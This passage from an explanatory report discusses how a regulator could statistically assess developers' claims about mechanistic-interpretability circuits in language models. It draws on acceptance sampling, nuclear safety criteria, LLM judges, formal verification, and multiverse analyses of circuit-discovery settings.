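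The closer the passing and failing levels are, the more testing they require. In an example from *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a lot of 500 items should pass at 5% defective and fail at 15%, which takes a sample of 51. Lowering the failing level to 8% raises the sample to 226, nearly half the lot.

Testing in two stages can reduce this work. The chapter compares a single sample of 134 items, with up to three defects allowed, with a plan that starts with 88. The inspector accepts the lot if the first 88 items contain at most one defect and rejects it if they contain four or more. With two or three defects, the inspector tests another 88 and accepts the lot if the total is at most four. Both plans accept a lot of 1,000 that is 5% defective about 8% of the time. If the lot is 1% defective, the two-stage plan uses about 106 items on average. An assessor whose ablation tests require substantial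 resources could also test in two stages.

But the regulator has to fix the stages in advance. A circuit that fails on 1% of prompts has about a 5% chance of passing the 299-prompt plan. If the developer can request a new sample of prompts after each rejection, five attempts raise that chance to 22%.

### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear regulators also must judge a system from a limited number of trials, because they can't stage hundreds of reactor accidents. In a water-cooled reactor, metal tubes called cladding enclose the fuel. If a pipe breaks and coolant escapes, the cladding heats up, and an emergency system has to cool it. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* limits the calculated peak cladding temperature to 2200 °F (about 1204 °C).

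From 1974, operators had to calculate this temperature using prescribed, pessimistic assumptions. Research later showed that the results were far too high and that this restricted some plants unnecessarily. Since 1988, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has allowed realistic simulations, as long as the operator estimates the uncertainty in the results and shows "a high level of probability" of staying within the limits.

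The regulation doesn't say how high the probability must be. The NRC staff accept 95% in *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989), mainly for consistency with standard engineering practice in similar calculations. One of the nuclear industry's best-known pass marks is therefore largely a convention. The guide also doesn't always require a separate confidence level. If the temperatures follow a bell curve, the operator can use the mean plus two standard deviations. This is slightly above the 95th percentile, and the difference covers uncertainty about the curve.

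Many analyses now use a stricter form called 95/95. *A More Realistic Uncertainty Analysis Approach for the LOCA Safety Criterion* (Kloos and Pointner, 2016) describes the German version for a loss-of-coolant accident (LOCA), in which the peak temperature must not exceed 1200 °C with a probability of at least 95%, at a confidence level of at least 95%. To show this, analysts assign a range and a probability distribution to every uncertain input, such as the fuel's properties or the plant's starting conditions. They draw a random value for each input, run the simulation, and repeat with new values.

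Wilks' formula, named after the statistician Samuel Wilks, gives the number of runs:

1 − βⁿ ≥ γ

Here β is the share of outcomes to cover and γ is the confidence. Let T be the temperature that 95% of outcomes stay below. Each run has a 95% chance of landing below T, so the chance that all n runs do is 0.95ⁿ. This is 5.1% for 58 runs and 4.8% for 59. With 59 runs, the highest result therefore reaches or exceeds T at least 95% of the time. If that result is no higher than 1200 °C, the analyst can conclude with 95% confidence that T isn't either. The formula works for any shape of distribution, and the number of runs doesn't depend on how many inputs are uncertain.

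However, Wilks' formula tends to overstate the temperature. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, tested it at Idaho National Laboratory on a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The true 95th percentile is 1.645. Over 10,000 repetitions, the highest of 59 draws averaged 2.313, which is 40.6% too high and close to the 99th percentile. The 40.6% is relative to the 95th percentile's distance from the mean, so the percentage error in an actual temperature would be smaller. If peak temperatures averaged 900 °C with a standard deviation of 50 °C, the true 95th percentile would be 982 °C and the average estimate 1,016 °C.

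Using a lower-ranked result from more runs reduces the error. With 153 runs, the analyst can use the fourth-highest result, which averaged 1.989, or 20.9% too high. *Non-parametric Statistical Safety Analysis Tools to Support ATR Conversion to LEU* (Hallee, 2019) recommends 153 runs for the safety analysis of Idaho's Advanced Test Reactor as it converts to low-enriched uranium. The older method took 1,200 runs of a simpler simulation.

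The choice of population also matters in reactor safety analysis. The German analysis simulates one fuel rod, modelled with deliberately pessimistic assumptions, and experts have disputed whether this rod reaches the highest temperature in the core. Kloos and Pointner describe an alternative that covers all 2,000 to 3,000 high-power rods. Requiring that none of them exceed the limit would still take 59 runs, but simulating every rod 59 times is impractical. Germany's reactor safety commission therefore formulated a weaker criterion that allows one rod to exceed the limit, which reduces the minimum to nine runs.

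This large saving depends on rods overheating independently. Nine clean runs establish, with 95% confidence, at least a 70% chance that no rod exceeds the limit. If rods are independent, a 70% chance that none exceeds it implies about a 95% chance that at most one does. But if rods tend to overheat together, hundreds could exceed the limit in the remaining 30% of accidents. The NRC raised a related concern about mixing different accidents in one population. Westinghouse's *Realistic LOCA Evaluation Methodology Applied to the Full Spectrum of Break Sizes* (2013) reports that the NRC asked the company to demonstrate that Wilks' assumptions hold when a single safety statement covers breaks of every size.

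### Using 59 behaviours

For circuits, the assessor would look at the lowest score instead of the highest temperature. If the lowest score among 59 randomly drawn behaviours clears the cutoff, the regulator can be 95% confident that at least 95% of the behaviours on the list clear it too. This test is the same as an acceptance plan with a 5% limit and no allowed failures, so it also works when a circuit has to score within a window. A short list needs a smaller sample. For example, 47 behaviours would be enough for a list of 200.

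Even after a pass, as many as 100 of the 2,000 behaviours in the invented filing could have circuits below the cutoff. To support the stronger claim that at least 99% of behaviours clear it, the assessor would have to draw 299. Most developers would also find the 59-behaviour plan harsh, because a developer with 99% of its circuits clearing the cutoff would pass only 55% of the time. Under Hallee's preferred plan, which tests 153 behaviours and allows up to three failures, the same developer would pass 93% of the time, and the regulator would have the same protection.

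Wilks' formula assumes each score is exact, but faithfulness scores are averages over a limited number of prompts. Suppose every circuit has a true score of 0.95, the cutoff is 0.9, and scores on single prompts have a standard deviation of 0.3, as in the earlier example. With 100 prompts per behaviour, each circuit has about a 5% chance of scoring below 0.9. Across 59 behaviours, the chance that at least one does is 94%, so a developer whose circuits all have true scores above the cutoff would almost always fail. With 400 prompts per behaviour, that chance falls to about 2.5%.

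### Why prompts are not independent cases

Testing 60 behaviours with 100 prompts each gives 6,000 results, and a developer may want to count them as 6,000 cases. But prompts for the same behaviour tend to succeed or fail together, since they depend on the same circuit and often share most of their wording. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent prompts would give an equally precise average:

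n_eff = k × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where k is the number of behaviours, m the number of prompts for each, and ρ the correlation between results for the same behaviour. If ρ is 0, every prompt counts in full. If ρ is 1, all the prompts for a behaviour give the same result, and the extra ones add nothing. With ρ = 0.5, the 6,000 prompts are worth 6,000 / 50.5 ≈ 119 independent ones.

| Behaviours | Prompts for each | Total prompts | Equivalent independent prompts |
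|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 600 | 109 |
| 60 | 100 | 6,000 | 119 |
| 600 | 10 | 6,000 | 1,091 |

With this correlation, prompts on 60 behaviours can provide at most as much information as 120 independent prompts, however many the assessor uses. To match the 299 prompts in the smallest acceptance plan, the assessor would need about 151 behaviours with 100 prompts each, or 165 with ten each. These figures are rough, because the formula describes the precision of an average and the plan requires zero failures.

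More prompts per behaviour still make each circuit's own score more precise, so the assessor has to divide a fixed budget between measuring each behaviour well and covering enough behaviours. To help choose that split, the assessor can run a pilot test and estimate ρ from how much results vary within and between behaviours. The assessor should also group near-copies, such as the same refusal in English and in Spanish, before counting behaviours.

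### Dangerous groups and worst cases

A simple random draw can miss a small group that matters more than the rest. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 behaviours concern weapons that could cause mass casualties. A random sample of 59 would miss all of them about 30% of the time. Stratified sampling avoids this by dividing the list into groups and sampling each separately. The assessor could test all 40 weapons behaviours and draw 59 from each of three other groups, for a total of 217.

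Requiring a filing to pass in every group does not raise the overall chance of false acceptance, because a filing with a bad group still has to pass that group's sample, which happens at most 5% of the time. It does raise the chance of false rejection, because a good filing can fail by chance in any group. If 99.9% of circuits in each of the three sampled groups clear the cutoff, the developer passes all three 84% of the time, compared with 94% for a single group.

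Assessors can also look for the hardest cases, such as long conversations, rare languages or prompts that disguise the request. Similarly, the NRC's 1989 guide lets an operator limit the full uncertainty calculation to the worst pipe break, provided the operator shows that the uncertainty for that break covers that of the other breaks. Physics and decades of experiments help identify the worst break in a reactor, though even the German experts disagreed about the hottest fuel rod. An assessor may have little more than a good guess about which cases are hardest for a language model.

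Results from hand-picked cases should stay separate from those of the random sample. If 10 of 40 difficult prompts fail, that doesn't show that the failure rate in the population is 25%, and if none fail, the sampling formulas give no confidence level for the untested prompts. Difficult cases are still useful because a single failure can refute a claim that allows no exceptions.

### When a model marks the answers

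A faithfulness score based on two possible next words needs no marking. But an assessor also has to check that the model shows the claimed behaviour, and deciding whether a long answer gives practical help with a weapon takes judgement. Reading tens of thousands of answers would take people too long, so assessors would probably use another language model as the judge. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to correct for the judge's mistakes.

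People first label a small random set of answers, and the judge labels the same set. The comparison gives the judge's true positive rate (TPR), the share of real failures it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of good answers it flags by mistake. The judge then labels a much larger set alone. If the highest acceptable failure rate is α, the equivalent rate of flagged answers is

α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

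Suppose, for example, that a judge flags 90% of real failures and 2% of good answers. For a 1% limit, the corrected limit is α′ = 0.02 + 0.88 × 0.01 = 2.88%. Without the correction, a model that never fails would have about 2% of its answers flagged, twice the limit. Under the 299-prompt plan, which allows no failures, that model would pass about once in 400 attempts.

The two rates are themselves estimates, so Feng and colleagues lower the threshold to allow for error in both sets:

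c = α′ − z × √( α′(1 − α′)/n_J + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n_1 + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n_0 )

The judge labels n_J answers alone, people find n_1 failures and n_0 good answers in the small set, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. If the judge labels 10,000 answers alone and people find 10 failures in a set of 1,000, the threshold falls from 2.88% to about 2.09%. A flawless model averages 2% and would pass only somewhat more than half the time. Most of the margin comes from uncertainty about the judge's false alarms, so having the judge label another 10,000 answers would barely help.

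Feng and colleagues prove that their test can detect more good models than the human labels alone, provided the judge is accurate enough. They acknowledge that a competing approach, prediction-powered inference, often makes better use of the same data. They prefer to estimate the judge's two error rates explicitly because the estimates help people choose a judge. The estimates would also help a regulator decide whether to approve one.

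When failure rates are low, people could instead review every answer the judge flags, which removes its false alarms. The invented judge would flag about 200 in 10,000 answers from a good model. The judge would still miss 10% of failures, so to rule out a true failure rate of 1%, an assessor would have to rule out a confirmed rate of 0.9%. If the 90% detection rate is right, that takes 332 answers with no confirmed failures instead of 299.

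### What sampling cannot reach

When no failures occur, the number of test cases needed to rule out a given failure rate with 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by that rate. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 cases, and one in a billion takes about 3 billion. Butler and Finelli's NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, works out what this means for software that controls aircraft or nuclear plants. Designers of such systems have aimed for a probability of failure between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ over missions of one to ten hours.

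A system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour mission fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Testers would wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000. Finding and fixing bugs doesn't avoid this problem. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. By their extrapolation, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and finding the last bug would take about 340,000 years.

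Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. Language models may partly qualify, since a developer can run millions of prompts in parallel. But they also point out that checking whether an answer is correct often takes longer than producing it. For a language model, the assessor would also need millions of prompts that differ in ways that matter, and because prompts cluster, there are far fewer of these than the total number of prompts.

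Others accept the limits but think some reliability claims are still possible. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measuring reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in all such cases. General standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and developers who only follow the standard may miss chances to reduce risk. An AI regulator could likewise require a numerical claim where sampling can support one and other safeguards where it can't.

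All these calculations also assume that the model in use receives the same mix of requests as the sample. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of short messages and 10% of long conversations. If long conversations are 1% of use, the overall failure rate is about 0.2%. If they grow to 10% of use, it rises to about 1.1%, and the model no longer meets a 1% limit, even though its weights haven't changed. Separate results for each group let the assessor recalculate the overall rate when the mix changes, and the regulator could require new tests when a group's share of use exceeds the share assumed.

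Recalculation doesn't help against people who search for failures and share them. A prompt that appears once in a billion randomly sampled prompts can become common within a day of someone posting it online.

### Proof over a range of inputs

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a range, including ones that no sample would contain. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, February 2026) applied this idea to circuits in image classifiers. The method defines a small range around each image in a set, containing every version in which the pixel values change by no more than a fixed amount. A circuit is input-robust if its output stays within a chosen tolerance of the full model's output for every image in those ranges.

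To check that a circuit's output stays within a set tolerance of the full model's, researchers join a copy of the circuit to the model so that both receive the same input. A verifier, a program that proves properties of neural networks, then tries to prove that the two outputs can never differ by more than the tolerance. To find the circuit, the researchers start with the whole model and remove one component at a time, leaving a component out only if the verifier can still prove this.

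They compared these circuits with ones from the same search using sampled images instead of proofs. Both versions used zero ablation.

| Image task | Sampled circuits that were robust | Average size, sampled | Average size, proved | Average time for a proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
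| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Sizes are given in neurons for the digits task and in filters (groups of neurons that detect a pattern) for the other tasks. All the proved circuits were robust, as the method guarantees. The sampled circuits took less than a second to find and were only slightly smaller, but most failed somewhere in the range. Hadad and colleagues also proved robustness to the ablation itself, by letting the replacement activity take any value that a range of inputs could produce. Only 33% to 63% of circuits found with ordinary zero or mean ablation met that standard.

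Their work also shows that tests that remove one component at a time can make unneeded components seem necessary. Suppose the correct output is B, and a circuit combines the signals B, A and A with an operation in which two identical signals cancel. Removing either A alone spoils the output, so each seems necessary, but both can be removed together because that leaves B. Hadad and colleagues show that, under certain conditions on the proved ranges, their search ends with a circuit from which no component or group of components can be removed.

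The method is far from ready for the models a regulator would worry about. It was tested on small image classifiers of the kind used in an annual verification competition, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers remain limited for state-of-the-art models. The basic search needs at least one proof attempt per component. At an optimistic one minute per attempt, testing the 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small would take more than three weeks.

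The method also suits text less well than images, because slightly altering a word, unlike slightly brightening a photograph, usually produces something that isn't a word. A proof could cover small changes to the numbers that represent a prompt inside a language model, but a rephrased request would probably fall outside the proved range. The assessor would still need a sampling plan to choose which prompts to build the ranges around.

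## Checking that the result does not depend on the analyst's settings

The circuit a developer finds may depend on the choice of ablation, metric and size threshold, so an analyst with equally reasonable settings might find a different one. A sampling plan doesn't address this, because it only guards against an unlucky draw of behaviours or prompts. An assessor can repeat the analysis with every combination of settings that a competent analyst could defend and count how often the conclusion stays the same.

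Statisticians use the term "multiverse analysis" for repeating an analysis on every dataset that reasonable processing choices could produce. *IPMAN* (2026) traces the idea to a 2016 proposal by Steegen and colleagues. Mahale applied it to circuits in August 2026.

### Mahale's experiment

Mahale used GPT-2 small and the indirect object task, and varied seven choices, taking every option from a published implementation:

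- the quantity the search uses to rank connections (six options)
- the ablation method (seven)
- the altered prompts (four)
- the metric that scores the circuit (four)
- the threshold for choosing the circuit's size (three)
- the wording of the prompts (two)
- the random seed, which determines the sample of prompts (five)

Two of the ablation methods don't use altered prompts, so ablations and altered prompts make 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations. The whole grid has 6 × 22 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 15,840 specifications. A seventh way of ranking connections crashed on every run. Mahale excluded it instead of repairing it because the study was also a test of the software.

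Mahale pre-registered the study, fixing the settings, decision rules and thresholds in a time-stamped plan before the main run. The plan came with two draft abstracts, one for each possible outcome. Without the plan, Mahale could have kept the options that made circuits look unstable after seeing the results.

A short program turned each circuit into a statement that a provider might put in its Annex IV documentation. For the person overseeing the system, the statement described where in the model the circuit mostly sits (early, middle or late layers) and its size (sparse, moderate or distributed). Only 7,561 specifications produced a statement, because no circuit met the threshold in the other 8,279.

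### Flip rate and modal share

Mahale measured agreement in two ways. The modal share is the fraction of specifications that lead to the most common conclusion:

π* = max n_c / N

where N is the number of specifications that gave a conclusion and n_c is the number that gave conclusion c. The flip rate is the probability that two specifications, picked at random, give different conclusions:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

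Suppose an assessor uses ten specifications to look for the circuit behind a model's refusals. Seven place it in the late layers, two in the early layers and one in the middle. The modal share is 7/10 = 70%. Of the 90 ordered pairs of specifications, 7 × 6 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 44 agree, so the flip rate is 1 − 44/90 ≈ 51%.

Under Mahale's rule, a claim is fit to file at tolerance α if π* ≥ 1 − α. The invented claim would fail even at 20%, the loosest of the plan's three tolerances (the others were 5% and 10%). The real results were worse, with a modal share of 41.1% and a flip rate of 73.2% (the highest possible rate for nine different statements is about 89%). The most common statement placed a distributed circuit in the early layers. The second most common, with 28.5%, placed a sparse circuit in the late layers. Two providers could therefore file conflicting accounts of the same model on the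 same task, and each could cite published settings.

Mahale also wrote a second, simpler set of statements for people entitled to an explanation under Article 86, and these failed too. Even the simplest version, which allowed only two statements, had a flip rate of 39.5% and a modal share of 72.9%.

As written, the rule doesn't check that the developer filed the most common conclusion. If 80% of specifications support one claim, a developer could file a different claim and still meet the 20% tolerance. The regulator should instead calculate the share of specifications that support the claim in the filing.

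A 20% tolerance also allows more disagreement than the figure suggests. With a modal share of 80%, two specifications chosen at random disagree about 32% to 36% of the time. Mahale's plan treated any flip rate (the rate of such disagreement) clearly above 20% as a sign of instability. Keeping the flip rate below 20% requires a modal share of about 89%.

### What standardising the settings achieves

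A regulator could try to solve the problem by fixing the most influential setting. The table shows the flip rate that remains when Mahale compares only specifications that share one setting.

| Choice fixed | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Quantity that ranks connections | 70.2% |
| Size threshold | 70.7% |
| Altered prompts | 70.9% |
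| Prompt wording | 72.3% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |

Fixing the metric lowers the flip rate the most, but still leaves it at 59.4%. A standards body could easily fix the wrong setting. The combination of ablation method and altered prompts accounted for 79% of the variation in circuit size, while the metric accounted for less than 1%. A body that looked only at the circuits would standardise the ablation method, which lowers the flip rate by only three percentage points.

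Circuit size matters more than any of the seven choices. The search determined this size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the flip rate fell to 27.5%. When the statement also left out size and gave only the layers, the rate was 27.1%.

Much of the conflict between early and late layers therefore comes from differences in circuit size. All 2,692 specifications that selected 5,000 or 10,000 connections produced the same statement. Judging by the counts, it was the early-layer statement, so these specifications account for most of its 3,107 appearances. A circuit with nearly a third of the model's connections could easily be weighted towards different layers from one with ten, even if both describe the model correctly.

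But the 27% figure understates how often small circuits flip, because it is an average that includes the largest circuits, whose flip rate was zero. The flip rate was between 34% and 58% at each size from 10 to 2,000 connections, and these are the circuits that people have the best chance of understanding.

The largest circuits agree because of their size. Random circuits with 1,000 or more connections also gave only one statement at each size, since they touch every component in the model. A developer could thus reach a modal share of 100% by filing a circuit so large that its description is almost uninformative. A size limit and a comparison with random circuits would guard against this. Mahale's discovered circuits did agree more often than random ones of equal size, which had a flip rate of 42.3%. When Mahale ignored size, the discovered circuits agreed less often, with a flip rate of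 73.2% compared with 67.7% for random ones.

The study covers one model and one task, and Mahale doesn't claim that the result holds for larger models. Mahale pre-registered a replication on Pythia-160m, which has a different architecture, but had not yet run it when the paper appeared. No revision with the results seems to have come out since.

Another limit is that the threshold rule discarded 52.3% of the specifications, leaving them without statements. It discarded them unevenly, so comprehensiveness, one of the four metrics, supplied 52% of the statements instead of a quarter. If the regulator counted a specification that finds no circuit as failing to support the claim, the most common statement's share would be 3,107 / 15,840, or about 20%. Mahale also calls the measured flip rate a lower bound because the software leaves out some defensible methods. That doesn't follow, since the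 missing methods might mostly support the most common statement.

### Different circuits, same computation?

Two circuits can look different and still compute the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this with a copying task. The model reads five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and has to produce the target. The words came from one of four bands of frequency in the training data, or from a mixture of all four. Three searches were run for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which had 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, giving 75 circuits.

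The paper measures overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 50 have an index of 50/150 ≈ 0.33. In the largest model, the average was 0.37 for circuits from different bands and only 0.39 for circuits from the same band, so most of the difference between circuits came from the search rather than the words.

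The differences also had little effect on what the circuits did. Connections found in only one band improved performance on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests detected a real difference in six small models that used separate components for two rules, which makes the negative result more convincing.

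If this explained Mahale's results, the flip rate would only show which of several equivalent circuits the search happened to return. Equivalent circuits should succeed and fail on the same prompts, so Mahale replied by checking which prompts each circuit got right. Pairs of circuits agreed on about 60% of prompts, but their Cohen's kappa was only 0.015, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Knowing that one circuit had succeeded on a prompt therefore gave almost no information about whether another would.

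The reply shows that the circuits are not interchangeable, but it is weaker evidence that they represent different mechanisms. The smallest circuits were right about 51% of the time, roughly what guessing between the two names would give, so many of them explain very little. The largest were right about 95% of the time. Two such circuits would agree on about 90% of prompts by chance, so kappa depends on a small number of errors. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* studied circuits that mostly worked well, and it kept the search method and task fixed while changing the words. Both findings could be correct for the circuits they describe.

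The objection affects how a developer should word the claim in a filing. A developer who lists certain connections as the mechanism needs to show that other specifications find them too. The lists could differ if the developer claims only that a certain computation takes place, but connections found under one specification would still need to work on the prompts used for another.

### When several explanations fit

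Sometimes more than one explanation meets every criterion, and no amount of data could rule out all but one. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) calls this non-identifiability. It distinguishes this from instability, in which circuits change between analyses, possibly because of noise that better methods could reduce.

The same group had demonstrated non-identifiability in an earlier study of networks that computed simple logic functions and were small enough to check every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error, a single circuit allowed several interpretations, and several algorithms matched the same network. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that the number of valid explanations grew dramatically with network size.

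Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found something similar in GPT-2. After finding one circuit for the indirect object task, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Each favoured the right name on every prompt with all other connections set to zero. This test is less demanding than matching the size of the model's preference, so either circuit could still fail a faithfulness cutoff.

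A necessity test would not have revealed the second circuit. When Chen and colleagues removed the first, the model answered only 46% of prompts correctly, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. The 96 shared connections may be essential to both circuits, or some of the remaining connections may interfere. In either case, an assessor who tested only the first circuit could conclude that it was both sufficient and necessary.

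In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested newer models with two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and set their activity to what it was on the first step alone. This often made the model prefer the intermediate answer, "France", to "Paris". Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. Across three models, the full group changed the preferred answer on 28 questions. On 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough to change it. Such pairs were more common when the model was less sure of its answer, although Yavuz noticed this pattern only after seeing some of the results.

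A regulator can accept a claim that a circuit is sufficient even if other sufficient circuits exist. A claim that the circuit is the only mechanism needs more evidence. The assessor could require a search for an alternative circuit that overlaps little with the first, as Chen and colleagues did, and reject the claim if the search finds one.

### How much of the instability is noise

Méloux and colleagues treat a circuit as a statistical estimate, which should come with a measure of how much it would change on new data. They searched for circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: indirect objects, greater-than, and subject–verb agreement (choosing a singular or plural verb to match its subject). One of the three ways they changed the prompts was bootstrap resampling, which draws a new set at random from the original prompts, so some appear more than once and others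 not at all.

| Change to the prompts | Average Jaccard index | Answers that differ from the full model's |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.56 | 44% |
| New prompts from the same source | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

The paraphrasing results leave out subject–verb agreement, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. For two circuits of equal size, an index of 0.8 means they share about 89 of every 100 connections. In their own bootstrap tests, the average was far below 0.8. One reason is that a connection's importance varies from prompt to prompt. Even when they measured importance exactly, its standard deviation was often close to half the mean. With the fast approximations that most searches use, the standard deviation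 often exceeded the mean.

Changing the settings had an even larger effect. On the greater-than task in one Llama model, two versions of the same search method found circuits with 10 and 28 connections that shared only three. On the indirect object task, one circuit had a Jaccard index of 0.07 with the most typical circuit. But the circuits for that task and model had at most 12 connections and gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts. A faithfulness cutoff would have rejected them all, so an assessor should apply the cutoff first and then measure stability among the circuits that pass.

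Better methods can remove some of the noise. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) developed a new way of scoring connections. When they resampled the prompts, the resulting circuits overlapped at least as much as with earlier methods, but phrasing still affected the results. In GPT-2 small, sentence templates for subject–verb agreement fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups had almost no connections in common. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model uses different circuits for different templates, and that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task because people can phrase the task in countless ways.

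Their result seems to conflict with the high overlap that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrased prompts. This may be because an average over many phrasings can stay stable while the circuits for individual phrasings differ. A developer whose circuit changes at random between samples can use more prompts or a better method. If the circuit changes with the phrasing, the developer should narrow the claim or file a separate circuit for each group of phrasings.

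### What a certified circuit guarantees

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a mathematical guarantee against one kind of instability. Their method deletes each prompt with a fixed probability p, runs the search on the remaining prompts, and repeats this 1,000 times. A connection enters the certified circuit if it appears in more than a set share, τ, of the runs. The method certifies a connection as outside the circuit if it is absent from more than that share. It leaves the other connections undecided and excludes them from the circuit.

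These decisions hold for any combination of up to r added, removed or replaced prompts, with 99.9% confidence, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

The formula follows from the random deletion of prompts. A run deletes all r edited prompts with probability pʳ, and the edits make no difference in that run. The edits can therefore lower the share of runs in which a connection appears by at most 1 − pʳ. The formula gives the largest r for which a connection whose share started above τ still appears in at least half of the runs.

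With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the default for the image experiments, r is 1, so the guarantee covers a change to a single image. Raising p to 0.99 increases r to 59, but each run then uses only about 1% of the data, so the dataset must be large. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit reached 100% accuracy with 13% of the connections, compared with 30% for the ordinary search. Certification took only about 2.4 times as long as running the search once, because the runs can share most of the computation.

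The guarantee covers only the prompts used to find the circuit, not the ablation, the metric or the analyst's other settings. It differs from Hadad and colleagues' proofs, which concern changes to the inputs of a circuit that is already fixed. In Mahale's study, the sample of prompts was the least influential of the seven choices, so certifying the circuits might have changed the flip rate very little. Certification would be more useful for a filing that lists individual connections, because Méloux and colleagues found that these vary considerably with the sample. It still can't show that the circuit is right, since a biased search could return the same wrong connections every time.

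*CIRCUS* (2026) applies a similar vote to one of the analyst's settings, the pruning threshold. It runs the search at different thresholds, counts how often each connection appears and rejects the unreliable ones, but it offers no formal guarantee. The resulting circuit may also not match the circuit from any single run, so the assessor would have to test its faithfulness separately.

### Who decides what is defensible

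Under Mahale's protocol, the developer must list the defensible options for each choice, with a citation for each option. The developer must also publish the code that turns circuits into claims, and report the modal share, the flip rate and how many specifications each option lost. The regulator doesn't have to decide which settings are correct, which makes the protocol easier to adopt. But the developer chooses which options to list, and the modal share depends on that choice.

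Suppose mean ablation places a circuit in the late layers and zero ablation places it in the early layers. With one specification of each, the modal share is 50%. The developer then adds eight published variants of mean ablation that differ only in the prompts they average over, and all eight also place the circuit in the late layers. The modal share rises to 90%, enough to pass at a tolerance of 10%, even though the two methods still disagree as much as before.

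Researchers in other fields have had the same dispute. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) cites Del Giudice and Gangestad's argument that most multiverse analyses don't justify why the alternatives they include are reasonable. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that too many alternatives, or poorly justified ones, can hide real effects, and that there is no "correct" multiverse. *ForkSCOPE* also describes a remedy from Heyman and colleagues, which is to ask independent raters which analyses are equivalent. A regulator could appoint a panel to do this before anyone sees the results. The panel would treat the nine versions of mean ablation as one option, which would return the modal share to 50%.

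A fixed list can also leave out choices that matter. Balaji and colleagues cite a study in which AI systems independently analysed the same data. Researchers identified 1,120 analytic choices in these analyses. About a third did not fit the list the researchers had prepared, and at least one of these changed the conclusion. The assessor should therefore be able to add specifications that neither the developer nor the panel thought of.

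Previous publication is weak evidence that an option is defensible. Zero ablation is widely published, yet Geng and colleagues found models in which it often ranked worse circuits above better ones. An option may also be sound but test a different claim from the one in the filing. In another experiment, Yavuz asked a small model about capital cities and found 12 neurons that seemed important. Setting their activity to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. Replacing it with their activity on questions about other capitals had almost no effect, because these neurons behaved nearly the same way on every question. The first result supports the claim that the answer depends on these neurons, while the second is evidence against the claim that they carry information about a particular city. The results would wrongly appear to conflict if the panel counted them for and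 against a single claim, so it has to choose specifications that test the claim in the filing.

Even with a good list, the modal share is not the probability that another analyst would agree. Mahale calculated no p-values across specifications because they form a designed grid, not a random sample of analysts. According to *IPMAN*, scholars tend to favour interpretations of a multiverse that focus on the specifications rather than the estimates. An assessor could do the same by checking which settings overturn a claim as well as how many do. If 85% of specifications support a claim and all the others use zero ablation, the assessor has one technical dispute to resolve. If the others are spread across every ablation and metric, the assessor has no single setting to investigate, and the developer would have to withdraw or narrow the claim.

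## Requiring independent replication

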